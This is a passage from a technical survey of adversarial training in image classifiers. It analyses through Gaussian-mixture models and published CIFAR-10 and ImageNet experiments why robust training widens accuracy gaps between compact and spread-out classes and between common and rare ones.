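The same logarithmic term appears under the square root. The interval widens as the budget grows. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, it runs from −1.36 to 1.36 without an attacker and from −1.82 to 1.82 with a budget of 0.25. The compact class's clean error falls from 17.4% to 6.9%, while the spread class's rises from 50.3% to 63.6%. The gap in clean error grows from 33 to 57 percentage points, even though the classifier could take any shape.

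Here the edge of the interval moves by 0.46, almost twice the budget. Frank shows that the boundary does not always move this far. If one class's curve rises and the other's falls around the point where they cross, then for small enough budgets there is a candidate for the robust boundary within ε of the crossing. In the worked example, the curves slope in opposite directions between the two centres, and the boundary moves by 0.58 for a budget of 1. When the classes share a centre, both curves fall as the distance from it grows, so the boundary has to move farther before the shifted curves are equal again.

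### From the best classifier to a trained one

These results describe classifiers with the lowest possible error rate, but practical training minimizes a smooth loss, which may lead to a different boundary. If several classifiers tied for the lowest robust error, their clean errors could still differ, so the class gap would depend on which one training found.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows when minimizing the adversarial version of a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, also minimizes robust error. For data with smooth enough distributions, this happens exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique, meaning that any two best classifiers differ only where the choice of label has no effect on robust error. For one-dimensional Gaussians with the same centre and unequal spreads, the best classifier is unique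 at every budget. With equal spreads and different centres, it is unique only while the budget is less than half the distance between the centres.

This supports applying the same-centre calculation to adversarial training with a convex loss. However, it assumes that the model can represent any function, so it does not cover the logistic regression in the simulation. A linear model trained with logistic loss may have a different boundary from the one in Theorem 2.

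### The objection in many dimensions

With many inputs, however, neither standard nor adversarial training need produce a gap. In the version of the worked example with 3,072 inputs, a sphere with a radius of 80 units around the compact class's centre separates the clean examples almost perfectly. The sphere lies more than 20 units from nearly every example, so an attacker who can move an example by only 1 unit can almost never get it across. Both classes therefore have clean and robust errors close to zero.

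The restriction to straight boundaries thus explains almost none of the gap in one dimension but almost all of it in 3,072 dimensions. Few general results cover the cases in between. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Morris and Murray that, under suitable conditions, the best robust regions approach the best ordinary ones as the budget shrinks to zero. According to Frank, there is still no general method for finding all the best robust classifiers in more than one dimension.

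Neural networks can draw curved boundaries, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. It would be a reasonable approximation if a network separated two classes along a few learned directions and could not use their difference in spread to tell them apart. The last layer of a typical image classifier is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute. But the theorem also requires the attack to shift every example equally, which is only approximately true in a network.

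## What happens to the gap as the training budget grows

The comparisons so far have been between standard training and adversarial training at a single budget. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) increased the training budget and found that average robust accuracy rose while the robust accuracies of the classes moved further apart. They also offered a proof that a Gaussian mixture behaves the same way. Jin and colleagues repeat the finding without qualification, but the proof is incomplete, and Ma and colleagues' measure of inequality tends to rise whenever average accuracy rises from a low level. Better evidence is that some classes lost robust accuracy as the training budget grew.

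### A model with two budgets

Ma and colleagues use a more general version of Xu and colleagues' model, in which the two classes can differ in frequency as well as spread, and the training budget can be smaller than the test budget. The classifier is still linear, and training still minimizes the average robust error at the training budget.

The training budget determines where the boundary b lies, while the test budget determines how far an attacker can push an example towards it. Let ε be the training budget, as before, and ε′ the test budget. In the notation of the previous sections, the robust errors in Theorem 5.3 are

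compact class: Φ(−(m + b − ε′)/σ)

spread class: Φ(−(m − b − ε′)/(kσ))

where b is the best boundary for classes with half-separation m − ε.

Ma and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of class-wise robust accuracy. With two classes, this is a quarter of the squared difference between their robust errors. According to Theorem 5.5, the variance increases with the training budget whenever one class has at least as large a spread as the other. The derivation also requires that the spread class be less than k times as common as the compact class. Ma and colleagues present this condition as a harmless choice of labels, but they have already used the labels to set which class has the larger spread.

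In their proof, they first show that a larger training budget moves the boundary towards the spread class, so the compact class's robust error falls and the spread class's rises. They then conclude that the squared difference between these errors grows, but that follows only if the spread class already has the higher robust error. If the compact class starts with the higher error, the same movement closes the gap before opening it in the other direction.

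### A counterexample

The worked example, with centres at −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, meets every condition of the theorem. At a test budget of 1.5, the compact class does worse than the other class after standard training. In the next table, the test budget stays at 1.5 while the training budget rises. The figures come from applying the formulas above to the example, not from the paper.

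| Training budget | Boundary | Robust error, compact (%) | Robust error, spread (%) | Average robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 43.6 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| 0.34 | −0.17 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | 33.8 | 38.6 | 36.2 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 33.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 11.9 | 53.6 | 32.7 |

Theorem 5.5 is false as stated, because the robust gap shrinks from 9.9 points to 4.8 and the variance falls by more than three-quarters as the training budget rises from 0 to 0.5. The gap reaches zero at a training budget of about 0.34, then grows to about 42 points when the two budgets match.

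The error arises because the test attacker can be stronger than the one the classifier trained against. Measured under an attack at the training budget, the compact class always has the larger margin in its own standard deviations, by an amount u − v. Any extra test budget costs the compact class more standard deviations than it costs the spread class. Under the test attack, the compact class's advantage is

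(u − v) − (ε′ − ε)(1 − 1/k)/σ

After standard training in the example, this is 0.49 − 0.75 = −0.26 standard deviations, so the compact class has the higher error. Whenever the training and test budgets are equal, the second term is zero and the spread class has the higher error.

The theorem becomes correct if we also require the spread class to be the worse one at the start. The example meets this condition for test budgets up to 0.98, including zero, the case in which Xu and colleagues proved that the clean gap widens. The gap also grows from the start if the training and test budgets rise together. It is 7.3 points when both budgets are 0, 13.6 at 0.5, 24 at 1 and 42 at 1.5.

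### When the classes have equal spread

To explain their experiments, Ma and colleagues turn to the simpler case in which both classes have the same spread. They write that adversarial training sacrifices the more vulnerable class to improve the average. In this case, the difference between the two margins, in standard deviations, is

σ ln R / (m − ε)

where R is the imbalance ratio, the frequency of the common class divided by that of the rare one. The more vulnerable class is simply the rarer class. If the classes are equally frequent, ln R is zero, and the gap is zero at every training budget.

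CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so the version of the theory based on unequal class sizes cannot explain results there. The version based on unequal spread could apply, but it needs the extra condition that the counterexample exposes.

For the equal-spread case, Theorem 5.7 states that the variance after adversarial training is at least as large as the variance after standard training, provided both budgets stay below certain limits. Hu and colleagues found two errors in the proof. Ma and colleagues write the ratio of the variances as an exponential multiplied by (m/(m − ε))², then replace the exponential with a different one, which Hu and colleagues say is unjustified. Ma and colleagues then assert that the resulting product is at least 1, which Hu and colleagues point out is wrong for small budgets. As the training budget approaches zero, the squared factor approaches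 1 while the new exponential stays below 1, so the product falls below 1.

Hu and colleagues conclude that these errors undermine the findings. But the theorem's conclusion still holds, because it follows directly from Theorem 5.3. When the spreads are equal, a test attack moves both classes the same number of standard deviations towards the boundary, so the rare class has the higher robust error at every test budget. A larger training budget moves the boundary towards the rare class, which raises its robust error and lowers the common class's. The argument requires only that the training budget be smaller than m.

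### The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Ma and colleagues trained ResNet18, ResNet50 and the wider WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using both PGD training and TRADES. The ℓ∞ training budgets were 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They tested each model with three attacks at budgets of 16/255 and 20/255, at least twice the usual 8/255. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) takes a single step, PGD-20 takes 20 smaller steps, and C&W (Carlini and Wagner) maximizes a different loss.

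With PGD training on CIFAR-10, both average robust accuracy and its variance across classes were higher at the largest training budget than at the smallest, for every network and attack. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where ResNet18's average accuracy under FGSM at 16/255 rose from 11.9% to 19.8% and its variance from 0.0125 to 0.0232. The paper has no error bars, and the WRN-32-10 results for FGSM at 20/255 look like a copying mistake because they almost duplicate those for PGD-20 at 16/255.

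Ma and colleagues also published ResNet50's robust accuracies for four CIFAR-10 classes under FGSM at 16/255. The last two columns are calculated from the variance and average they report across all ten classes.

| Training budget | cat (%) | deer (%) | horse (%) | ship (%) | Average, ten classes (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Standard deviation ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 0.39 |
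| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 | 15.4 | 0.41 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 | 17.7 | 0.45 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 19.7 | 0.48 |

"Ship" gained 28.2 points and "cat" lost 4.2. The gap between them more than doubled, from 22.2 points to 54.6.

The experiments don't test whether the gap narrows at first, as it does in the counterexample. The smallest training budget was 4/255, and "cat" was already far behind "ship" there.

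### Why the variance can mislead

Like absolute gaps, the variance depends on overall accuracy. If every class's accuracy rises by the same factor, the variance rises by the square of that factor.

For ResNet18 under PGD-20 at a test budget of 16/255, the spread in class accuracies grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to average accuracy. As the training budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the variance rose about thirteenfold, from 0.0010 to 0.0128. But average accuracy rose from 3.5% to 22.5%, a factor of 6.4, and multiplying every class's accuracy by 6.4 would have raised the variance about fortyfold. The ratio of the standard deviation to the average fell from about 0.9 to 0.5. This ratio fell for all three networks under both PGD-20 and C&W at that test budget. It rose for ResNet50 under FGSM, as the table shows, so the evidence of growing relative inequality depends on the network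 and the attack.

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, a later paper by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), uses the relative measure, the standard deviation divided by the average. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, this ratio is 0.436 after standard training and 0.283 after PGD training. The average accuracies are 18.6% and 56.7%, so the standard deviations are 8.1 and 16.0 points. Adversarial training therefore nearly doubled the absolute spread of robust accuracy across classes while reducing the relative spread by about a third. On clean images, both measures rose, and the ratio went from 0.035 to 0.118.

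The five ImageNet models audited by Shah and colleagues show the same conflict. With each step up in RobustBench accuracy, the difference between the highest and lowest class scores rises, from 1.126 to 1.231 overall, while the Gini coefficient falls, from 0.454 to 0.299. The difference cannot exceed about 1.25 on the audit's scale, so it had little room to grow.

Whether the gap between classes grows relative to the average depends on whether the average is of accuracy or of error. In the ResNet18 results under PGD-20, average robust error fell from 96.5% to 77.5%, while the standard deviation across classes rose from about 0.03 to 0.15 times that average. Relative to average robust accuracy, the standard deviation fell.

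Ma and colleagues also tried to reduce the variance directly by adding a training penalty for differences between the classes' losses. For ResNet18 trained at 16/255, the penalty lowered the variance under FGSM at 16/255 from 0.0352 to 0.0332 and left average accuracy about the same. Even with the penalty, the variance nearly doubled between the smallest and largest training budgets.

### The fall in "cat" accuracy

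The loss on "cat" is stronger evidence than the variance because a general rise in accuracy cannot produce it. ResNet50's average accuracy under FGSM increased by a factor of 1.43. If every class had improved by that factor, "cat" would have risen from 12.0% to about 17%. Instead it fell to 7.8%, which is a loss in both absolute and relative terms, whether measured by accuracy or error.

The Gaussian mixture also predicts this. In the worked example, with a test budget of 1.5, the spread class's robust accuracy falls from 66.3% after standard training to 46.4% after adversarial training with a budget of 1.5, while the average rises.

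The drop is small, though, and Ma and colleagues published it for only one network and a single-step attack. A stronger attack could hardly show it, because the model trained at 4/255 averaged only 3.3% accuracy under PGD-20 at the same test budget, so a weak class's accuracy had little room to fall. With 1,000 test images per class, a fall from 12.0% to 7.8% is larger than sampling noise would usually produce, but a weak class's accuracy also varies during training. *CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a training run in which worst-class robust accuracy was 23.5% at epoch 108 and 28.1% at epoch 110, two passes through the training data later, while the average changed by only 0.6 points. A single comparison between two models could therefore show a 4-point difference by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because accuracy on "cat" fell steadily over four training budgets,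 and accuracy on "deer" fell similarly.

### How individual classes respond to different budgets

Wei and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging each class's accuracy over 20 epochs. They trained eight models on CIFAR-10 with training budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested them with a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. Over epochs 101 to 120, when average robust accuracy was highest, robust accuracy on the easy classes kept rising as the training budget grew to 16/255. The hard classes, especially "bird", "cat" and "deer", lost robust accuracy once the training budget exceeded 8/255.

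Over epochs 181 to 200, larger budgets helped every class. By then robust overfitting had set in, meaning that robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger budgets helped mainly by reducing this overfitting. Whether a larger training budget harms the weak classes can therefore depend on when training stops.

They found a related pattern with TRADES. Giving more weight to robustness made the easy classes more robust and barely reduced their clean accuracy, while the hard classes gained little robustness and lost much more clean accuracy.

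To explain such differences, Wei and colleagues analyse a model whose classifier has no constant term, so the boundary cannot shift towards either class. Each example has one robust feature, which is +1 or −1 and which the attacker cannot flip. This feature matches the label with probability p₊ in the easy class and p₋ in the hard class, where p₊ > p₋ > 1/2. Each example also has d weak features, which the attacker can change. Each weak feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of η in one class and −η in the other. Training sets only w, the weight on the robust feature relative to the weight on each weak one.

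For a training budget ε below η, the best choice is

w = ln(p/(2 − p)) / (2(η − ε))

where p is p₊ + p₋. A larger budget makes the weak features less useful, so w increases and the classifier relies more on the robust feature. Because that feature is less reliable in the hard class, the hard class has lower clean and robust accuracy at every w. Its clean accuracy also peaks at a smaller w. Beyond the easy class's peak, each further increase in w costs the hard class more clean accuracy than it costs the easy class. Wei and colleagues measure robust accuracy at a test budget of 2η, enough to reverse the average signal of every weak feature, and prove that the hard class always gains less of it as w increases.

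A direct calculation with one weak feature, η = 0.4, p₊ = 0.85 and p₋ = 0.70 illustrates the size of the effect. Raising the training budget from 0 to 0.2 roughly doubles w, from 1.55 to 3.09. Clean accuracy rises from 84.7% to 85.0% in the easy class but falls from 72.0% to 70.1% in the hard class. Robust accuracy rises from 74.7% to 84.7% in the easy class and from 62.0% to 69.8% in the hard class. Both the clean and robust gaps widen from 12.7 to 14.9 points.

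In this model, the two gaps are always equal and have the value

(p₊ − p₋) [Φ((w + dη)/√d) + Φ((w − dη)/√d) − 1]

The bracket never exceeds 1, so the gap cannot be larger than p₊ − p₋, which is 15 points in the example. A larger training budget can only expose a difference in reliability that the weak features had partly masked.

The theory explains why the hard classes improve more slowly but not why they lose robust accuracy beyond 8/255, since it implies that the hard class's robust accuracy keeps rising. The Gaussian mixture instead fails to explain the initial gains. It implies that the spread class loses robust accuracy from the first increase in the training budget, but in the 2021 measurements, adversarial training at 8/255 improved the robust accuracy of every CIFAR-10 class. Both effects might occur in a network. Every class might first gain robust accuracy as the network stops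 relying on fragile features, and the hard classes might then lose it as the boundary moves towards them, but neither paper tests this.

Wei and colleagues tested giving each class its own training budget. They multiplied the usual budget of 8/255 by the sum of 0.5 and the class's robust accuracy on the training data, so hard classes got smaller budgets and easy classes got larger ones. Under AutoAttack, average robust accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and worst-class accuracy from 20.1% to 22.8%.

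The Gaussian mixture predicts that this change does harm. In the worked example, replacing a training budget of 1 for both classes with 1.25 for the compact class and 0.75 for the spread class moves the boundary another 0.25 units towards the spread class. At a test budget of 1, the spread class's robust error then rises from 35.2% to 39.9%. The improvement that Wei and colleagues measured therefore suggests that the moving boundary is not the whole explanation, although the improvement is only about twice the standard deviation between their baseline runs. Their comparison also includes the method of Xu and colleagues, which enlarges the budgets of weak classes, a change that should help according to the Gaussian model. Compared with ordinary TRADES, that method raised worst-class accuracy from 21.7% to 25.4% but lowered average accuracy from 48.3% to 45.9%. Because it also gives weak classes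 more weight in training, the result does not show how much of the gain came from the larger budgets.

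## Classes of unequal frequency

When one class has more examples than the other, adversarial training moves the decision boundary towards the rarer class, even if both classes have the same spread. Average error counts every example once, so mistakes on the rarer class add little to it. As an attack pushes the two classes closer together, minimizing average error means misclassifying more of the rarer class.

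### The boundary between a common and a rare class

Suppose the common class has mean −m and the rare class mean +m, both have a standard deviation of 1, and there are R common examples for every rare one. As before, adversarial training with a budget of ε finds the boundary that standard training would find for centres at −(m − ε) and +(m − ε). At that boundary, the two bell curves have equal height once each is weighted by its class's frequency:

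R φ(b + m − ε) = φ(b − m + ε)

Taking logarithms gives ln R = 2b(m − ε), so the boundary is

b = ln R / (2(m − ε))

The midpoint between the classes is at zero, so b is the shift towards the rare class. It grows without limit as ε approaches m, so the boundary can pass the rare class's centre. Unequal spread has a milder effect. In the earlier worked example, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary never gets beyond 1.36 while ε is below m, and the centre of the more spread-out class is at 2.

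The next table applies the formula to m = 2 and R = 10, with the test budget equal to the training budget.

| Training budget | Boundary | Clean error, common (%) | Clean error, rare (%) | Robust error, common (%) | Robust error, rare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.3 | 10.9 | 1.2 | 23.2 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 56.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.30 | under 0.1 | 61.9 | 0.3 | 96.4 |

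The classifier predicts the rare class when 2(m − ε)x is greater than ln R. The left side is the evidence from the input x, and the right side is the advantage that the common class gets from its frequency. An attack weakens the evidence but leaves this advantage unchanged. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* describes this as an amplified imbalance, because a classifier that ignores the attacker would have the same boundary if ln R were divided by 1 − ε/m. When ε is half of m, this doubles ln R, which is equivalent to squaring R, so adversarial training treats a 10-to-1 imbalance as standard training would treat one of 100 to 1.

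The paper proves this for ℓ2 attacks in any number of dimensions and classifiers of any shape. The proof starts from an arbitrary classifier and the region it assigns to each class. Among all regions containing a given share of a Gaussian cloud, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) gains the least of the cloud when it expands by ε in every direction. Replacing each region with a half-space therefore doesn't increase robust error. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best test between two distributions, implies that the two half-spaces leave no gap between them, so they can form a single linear classifier whose clean and robust errors are no higher than the original's.

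A curved boundary therefore can't remove this gap, whereas in 3,072 dimensions a spherical boundary removes almost all of the gap caused by unequal spread. More data or a larger network wouldn't help either, as long as the goal is the lowest average robust error. A single classifier can minimize both clean and robust error only if the classes are equally common. The paper illustrates the conflict with an example in which the rare class makes up 20% of the data, each class centre is one standard deviation from the midpoint, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. By the formulas above, adversarial training lowers the average robust error from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises the average clean error from 11.2% to 13.7%. The rare class's clean error rises from 37.9% to 65.0%.

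Frequency and spread combine simply. When the compact class is R times as common as the spread class, the equation for the two margins becomes

u² − v² = 2 ln(kR)

Being k times narrower thus gives a class the same advantage as being k times more common. If the spread class is k times as common as the compact one, the two effects cancel, which is why Ma and colleagues had to exclude larger ratios from their theorem.

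### Can adversarial training make a rare class less robust?

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, use the same model with many inputs, each carrying an equal class signal stronger than the ℓ∞ budget. They prove that the rare class has a higher robust error after adversarial training than after standard training. In their example with m = 2, R = 10 and an attack budget of 1, the rare class's robust error rises from 33.6% with standard training to 56.0% with adversarial training. The common class's robust error falls from 5.8% to 1.6%, and the average falls from 8.3% to 6.5%.

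To test this on images, Cho and colleagues used a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have fewer training images than others. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 2/255, the adversarially trained network was more robust overall, but the standard network was more robust on the rare classes. At the usual budget of 8/255, the attack fools the standard network on nearly every image, so that network could hardly have been more robust on the rare classes.

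The result also depends on the assumption that the attacker can't cancel the signal in any input. If a standard classifier relies on inputs that the attacker can cancel, adversarial training can help the rare class too. Weighing this benefit against the effect of the moving boundary requires a more general theory.

### A change of direction and a change of norm

Hu and colleagues allow the two class centres to be anywhere and the noise to have any covariance matrix Σ, provided both classes share it. Let Δ be the vector from the common class's centre to the rare one's. The best standard weights u satisfy

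Σu = Δ

and the best robust weights v satisfy

Σv = Δ − 2εg

where g is the gradient of the dual norm of v. For an ℓ∞ attack, g consists of the signs of the weights, so the attacker reduces the difference between the centres by 2ε in every input that the classifier uses.

The size of each weight vector, relative to the noise, is r = √(uᵀΣu) for the standard classifier and s = √(vᵀΣv) for the robust one. Theorem 3.1 gives the clean errors, which are equivalent to these margins in standard deviations:

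standard training: r/2 ∓ (ln R)/r

adversarial training: v·Δ/(2s) ∓ (ln R)/s

The minus sign applies to the rare class and the plus sign to the common class. In one dimension, with unit variance, r is 2m and s is 2(m − ε), which gives the boundary derived above.

The first term is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint, measured along the classifier's direction. Standard training already uses the direction that maximises this distance, so any change of direction shortens it. Therefore, if the classes are equally common, adversarial training raises the clean error of both classes whenever it changes the direction (Theorem 3.3).

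The second term is the shift towards the rare class. Hu and colleagues prove that s is always smaller than r, so adversarial training always increases this shift. Adversarial training therefore widens the clean gap whenever R exceeds 1 (Theorem 3.6). The widening grows with R as long as the rare class's clean error is at most 50%. Hu and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the smaller norm, but their proof shows that the change of direction also contributes. When both margins are shorter, a shift of the same size produces a larger difference in error.

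The smaller norm has a parallel in regression. Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, choosing the weights β that minimize the squared error. Regularized regression adds a penalty, λ‖β‖, that discourages large weights. With N data points in a matrix X and their target values in Y, the best weights satisfy

XᵀXβ = XᵀY − Nλg

This equation has the same form as the one for v, with XᵀX in place of Σ, XᵀY in place of Δ and Nλ/2 in place of ε. A larger training budget therefore acts like a stronger penalty. For an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty is on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the lasso, which shrinks the weights and sets the weakest to zero. The penalty does not apply to the frequency term ln R, so that term has more influence as the weights shrink.

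### An example with 52 features

Hu and colleagues illustrate both effects with 4 robust features, whose class means are −1 and +1, and 48 non-robust features, whose class means are −0.5 and +0.5. Each feature has independent noise with variance 1. The common class is e² (about 7.4) times as frequent as the rare one. They compare standard training with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.75. The intermediate rows below come from applying their formulas to smaller budgets.

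| Training budget | Centre to midpoint (standard deviations) | Shift towards rare class | Clean error, rare (%) | Clean error, common (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 3.93 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 3.46 | 0.72 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 15.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50.0 | 0.003 |

Standard training uses all 52 features. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 or more can cancel the 48 weak ones, so the robust classifier drops them, and the distance from each class centre to the midpoint falls to 2. If the classes were equally common, dropping these features would give both classes a clean error of 2.3%. With the imbalance but no attacker, a classifier restricted to the four robust features would have an error of 6.7% on the rare class. The shrinking weights raise that error from 6.7% to 50%.

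The 50% figure is dramatic partly because, at a budget of 0.75, even the best robust classifier barely improves on one that labels everything as the common class. Their average robust errors are 11.7% and 11.9%.

This example also shows where the result of Cho and colleagues stops applying. Under an attack of 0.75, the rare class's robust error is 93.3% after either standard or adversarial training, because the benefit of dropping the weak features exactly offsets the harm from the moving boundary. At a milder imbalance of 2 to 1, adversarial training would reduce this error from 90.9% to 57.7%. At imbalances above e² to 1, it would increase the error.

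### Covariance and the size of the budget

Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, work out how much the change of direction costs. For an ℓ∞ attack and any shared covariance, they write the best robust classifier with weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − εz)

and a constant of half the logarithm of the frequency ratio. The vector μ points from the midpoint to one class centre, and z is the attack pattern, with entries between −1 and 1, that brings the centres closest together relative to the noise. They also prove that no classifier of any other shape has a lower average robust error. The constant depends on neither the covariance nor the budget, so those affect the boundary only through the weights.

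With equal frequencies, adversarial training leaves the direction unchanged only under strict conditions. If the noise is independent across inputs, all inputs that carry class signal must carry it at the same strength, which must be at least ε. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider this implausible for real data, so some loss of clean accuracy is almost unavoidable. But they prove that, for small budgets, the loss is at most proportional to ε² and vanishes rapidly as the classes become easier to separate. In the 52-feature example, a budget of 0.25 reduces the distance to the midpoint by less than 2%.

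The same budget increases the shift towards the rare class by about 75%. For small budgets, the extra shift is proportional to ε rather than ε², so a gap between classes can start to open before the average clean error changes much.

Larger budgets can reverse the usual effect of class imbalance on average error. A standard classifier's average clean error is highest when the classes are equally common, because an imbalance makes the label easier to guess. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that a robust classifier's average clean error can instead have a local minimum at equal frequencies. In one dimension, this happens once the budget exceeds half of m. With m = 2 and a training budget of 1.5, going from equal frequencies to a 10-to-1 imbalance raises the robust classifier's average clean error from 2.3% to 5.6%, while the same change lowers a standard classifier's error to 1.2%. At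 100 to 1, the robust classifier's error falls to 1.0%, because it labels nearly everything as the common class and is nearly always right.

### Heavy-tailed classes

The widening depends on how quickly the class distributions fall off. A normal curve drops so fast that an input far out on the rare class's side is overwhelming evidence for that class. Hu and colleagues compare the normal distribution with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose height, far from its centre, falls only as the inverse square of the distance. With Cauchy distributions, the two classes are almost equally likely to produce an input far from both centres.

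The evidence for the rare class therefore has an upper limit. With Cauchy classes of scale 1 centred at −2 and 2, no input is more than 17.9 times as likely under the rare class as under the common one. If the common class is more frequent than that, the best classifier ignores the input and always predicts the common class. Theorem 4.5 gives a simple sufficient condition,

R ≥ 2 + 4D²

where D is the largest difference between the class centres in any single input. Standard and adversarial training then both give a clean gap of 100 points, so adversarial training can't widen it.

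Theorem 4.7 shows that when the class centres are far apart compared with the budget and the imbalance, adversarial training raises the common class's clean error and lowers the rare class's. In a direct calculation with centres at −2 and 2, a 2-to-1 imbalance and a training budget of 0.5, the boundary moves back from 0.43 to 0.38. The rare class's clean error falls from 18.1% to 17.6% and the common class's rises from 12.4% to 12.7%, so the gap narrows from 5.7 points to 4.9.

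With normal curves, the evidence always changes more slowly with the input as the centres move closer together, so it takes a larger shift to offset a given imbalance. With Cauchy curves, the evidence near the midpoint changes faster as the centres approach, until each is one unit from it. But once the budget exceeds 1.5 in this example, labelling everything as the common class gives the lowest average robust error, and the clean gap jumps to 100 points. Heavy tails can thus leave the gap unchanged, narrow it or widen it abruptly.

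### Experiments with imbalanced data

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of classes, removing examples from one class to create imbalances of 2, 5 and 10 to 1. The datasets included a synthetic Gaussian mixture with 100 inputs, the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, and cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They used linear classifiers for the Gaussian mixture and MNIST, and a small network with two linear layers for CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy, averaged over five runs, for one of the six attack settings they tried on each dataset.

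| Data and training | R = 1, common / rare (%) | R = 2 (%) | R = 5 (%) | R = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Gaussian, adversarial | 94 / 95 | 98 / 89 | 99 / 77 | 99 / 72 |
| MNIST, standard | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 97 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99 / 96 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 88 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 71 / 74 | 90 / 33 | 99 / 5 | 100 / 0 |
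| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 51 / 65 | 94 / 18 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

On the Gaussian data and MNIST, adversarial training widened the gap, especially at higher imbalances, as the theory predicts. The pattern also appeared with a deep network, a ResNet18 that distinguished cars from edible fruit in ImageNet. Depending on the attack, adversarial training widened its clean gap by 2 to 8 points at an imbalance of 2 to 1 and by 14 to 50 points at 10 to 1.

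On CIFAR-10, adversarial training added 19 points to the accuracy gap at a class ratio of 2 to 1. It added nothing at 10 to 1, because the standard network already labelled every image as the common class. Hu and colleagues compare this with the Cauchy case and suggest that CIFAR-10 has heavier tails than MNIST. To check, they rescaled each dataset to make its covariance the identity matrix, then measured the share of images farther than √d from the mean, where d is the number of inputs. The share was 52% for both CIFAR-10 classes, 13% and 16% for the two MNIST digits, and zero for ImageNet.

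This is weak evidence for heavy tails. In a d-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance and large d, the squared distance from the mean averages d and varies little, so about half of all points lie beyond √d. CIFAR-10's 52% is about what a Gaussian would give. MNIST's lower share could partly reflect the many pixels near the edges of its images that hardly vary.

A Gaussian mixture can also produce the CIFAR-10 pattern if its classes overlap heavily. Accuracies of 71% and 74% on balanced data correspond to class centres about 0.6 standard deviations from the midpoint between them. With that separation and a 10-to-1 imbalance, the rare class's accuracy would be only 9% after standard training. A training budget of 0.3 would widen the clean gap by about 30 points at 2 to 1, 24 at 5 to 1 and 10 at 10 to 1, so the widening would shrink as the imbalance grew. This is consistent with Theorem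 3.6, which guarantees growth only while the rare class's error is at most 50%.

Hu and colleagues also tried to rule out two other explanations, a shortage of data and a weak network. When they cut the MNIST training set to 53 common and 5 rare images, accuracy on the rare digit fell only to 88%, so a shortage of data alone doesn't cause a collapse on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a larger convolutional network raised accuracy on the rare class from 0% to 23% at a ratio of 10 to 1. They considered this change too small to matter, but it shows that the original network's weakness was part of the problem.

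Their experiments on synthetic Cauchy data don't settle the role of heavy tails either. The two classes were barely separable, with accuracies near 50% when balanced, and models from both kinds of training mostly predicted the common class when the classes were imbalanced. The experiments therefore didn't test the well-separated case, in which Theorem 4.7 predicts a narrower gap.

### Removing the effect of frequency

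If the head start ln R causes the gap, cancelling it during training should help the rare class. Balanced softmax does this by adding a multiple of the logarithm of each class's size to that class's score in the training loss. The network no longer has to learn a preference for common classes, and the added terms are dropped at test time.

Cho and colleagues compared adversarial training with and without this correction on long-tailed CIFAR-10, where the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest. The correction raised clean accuracy on the rare tail class from 12.7% to 63.2% and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 1.0% to 22.0%. Average clean accuracy rose from 52.7% to 68.4%. Much of the rare class's lost accuracy therefore came from the preference for common classes. The correction didn't recover all of it, since they found that ordinary PGD training on balanced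 data still gave the rare classes more robustness.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, propose using the training budgets themselves to correct the imbalance. They first prove that, in a Gaussian model with robust and non-robust features, the sign of the classifier's constant term determines which class has the higher error, both clean and robust. A constant of zero makes the classes equal. In one dimension, with a budget ε₁ for the common class and ε₂ for the rare class, their condition for a zero constant becomes

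(m − ε₁)² − (m − ε₂)² = 2 ln R

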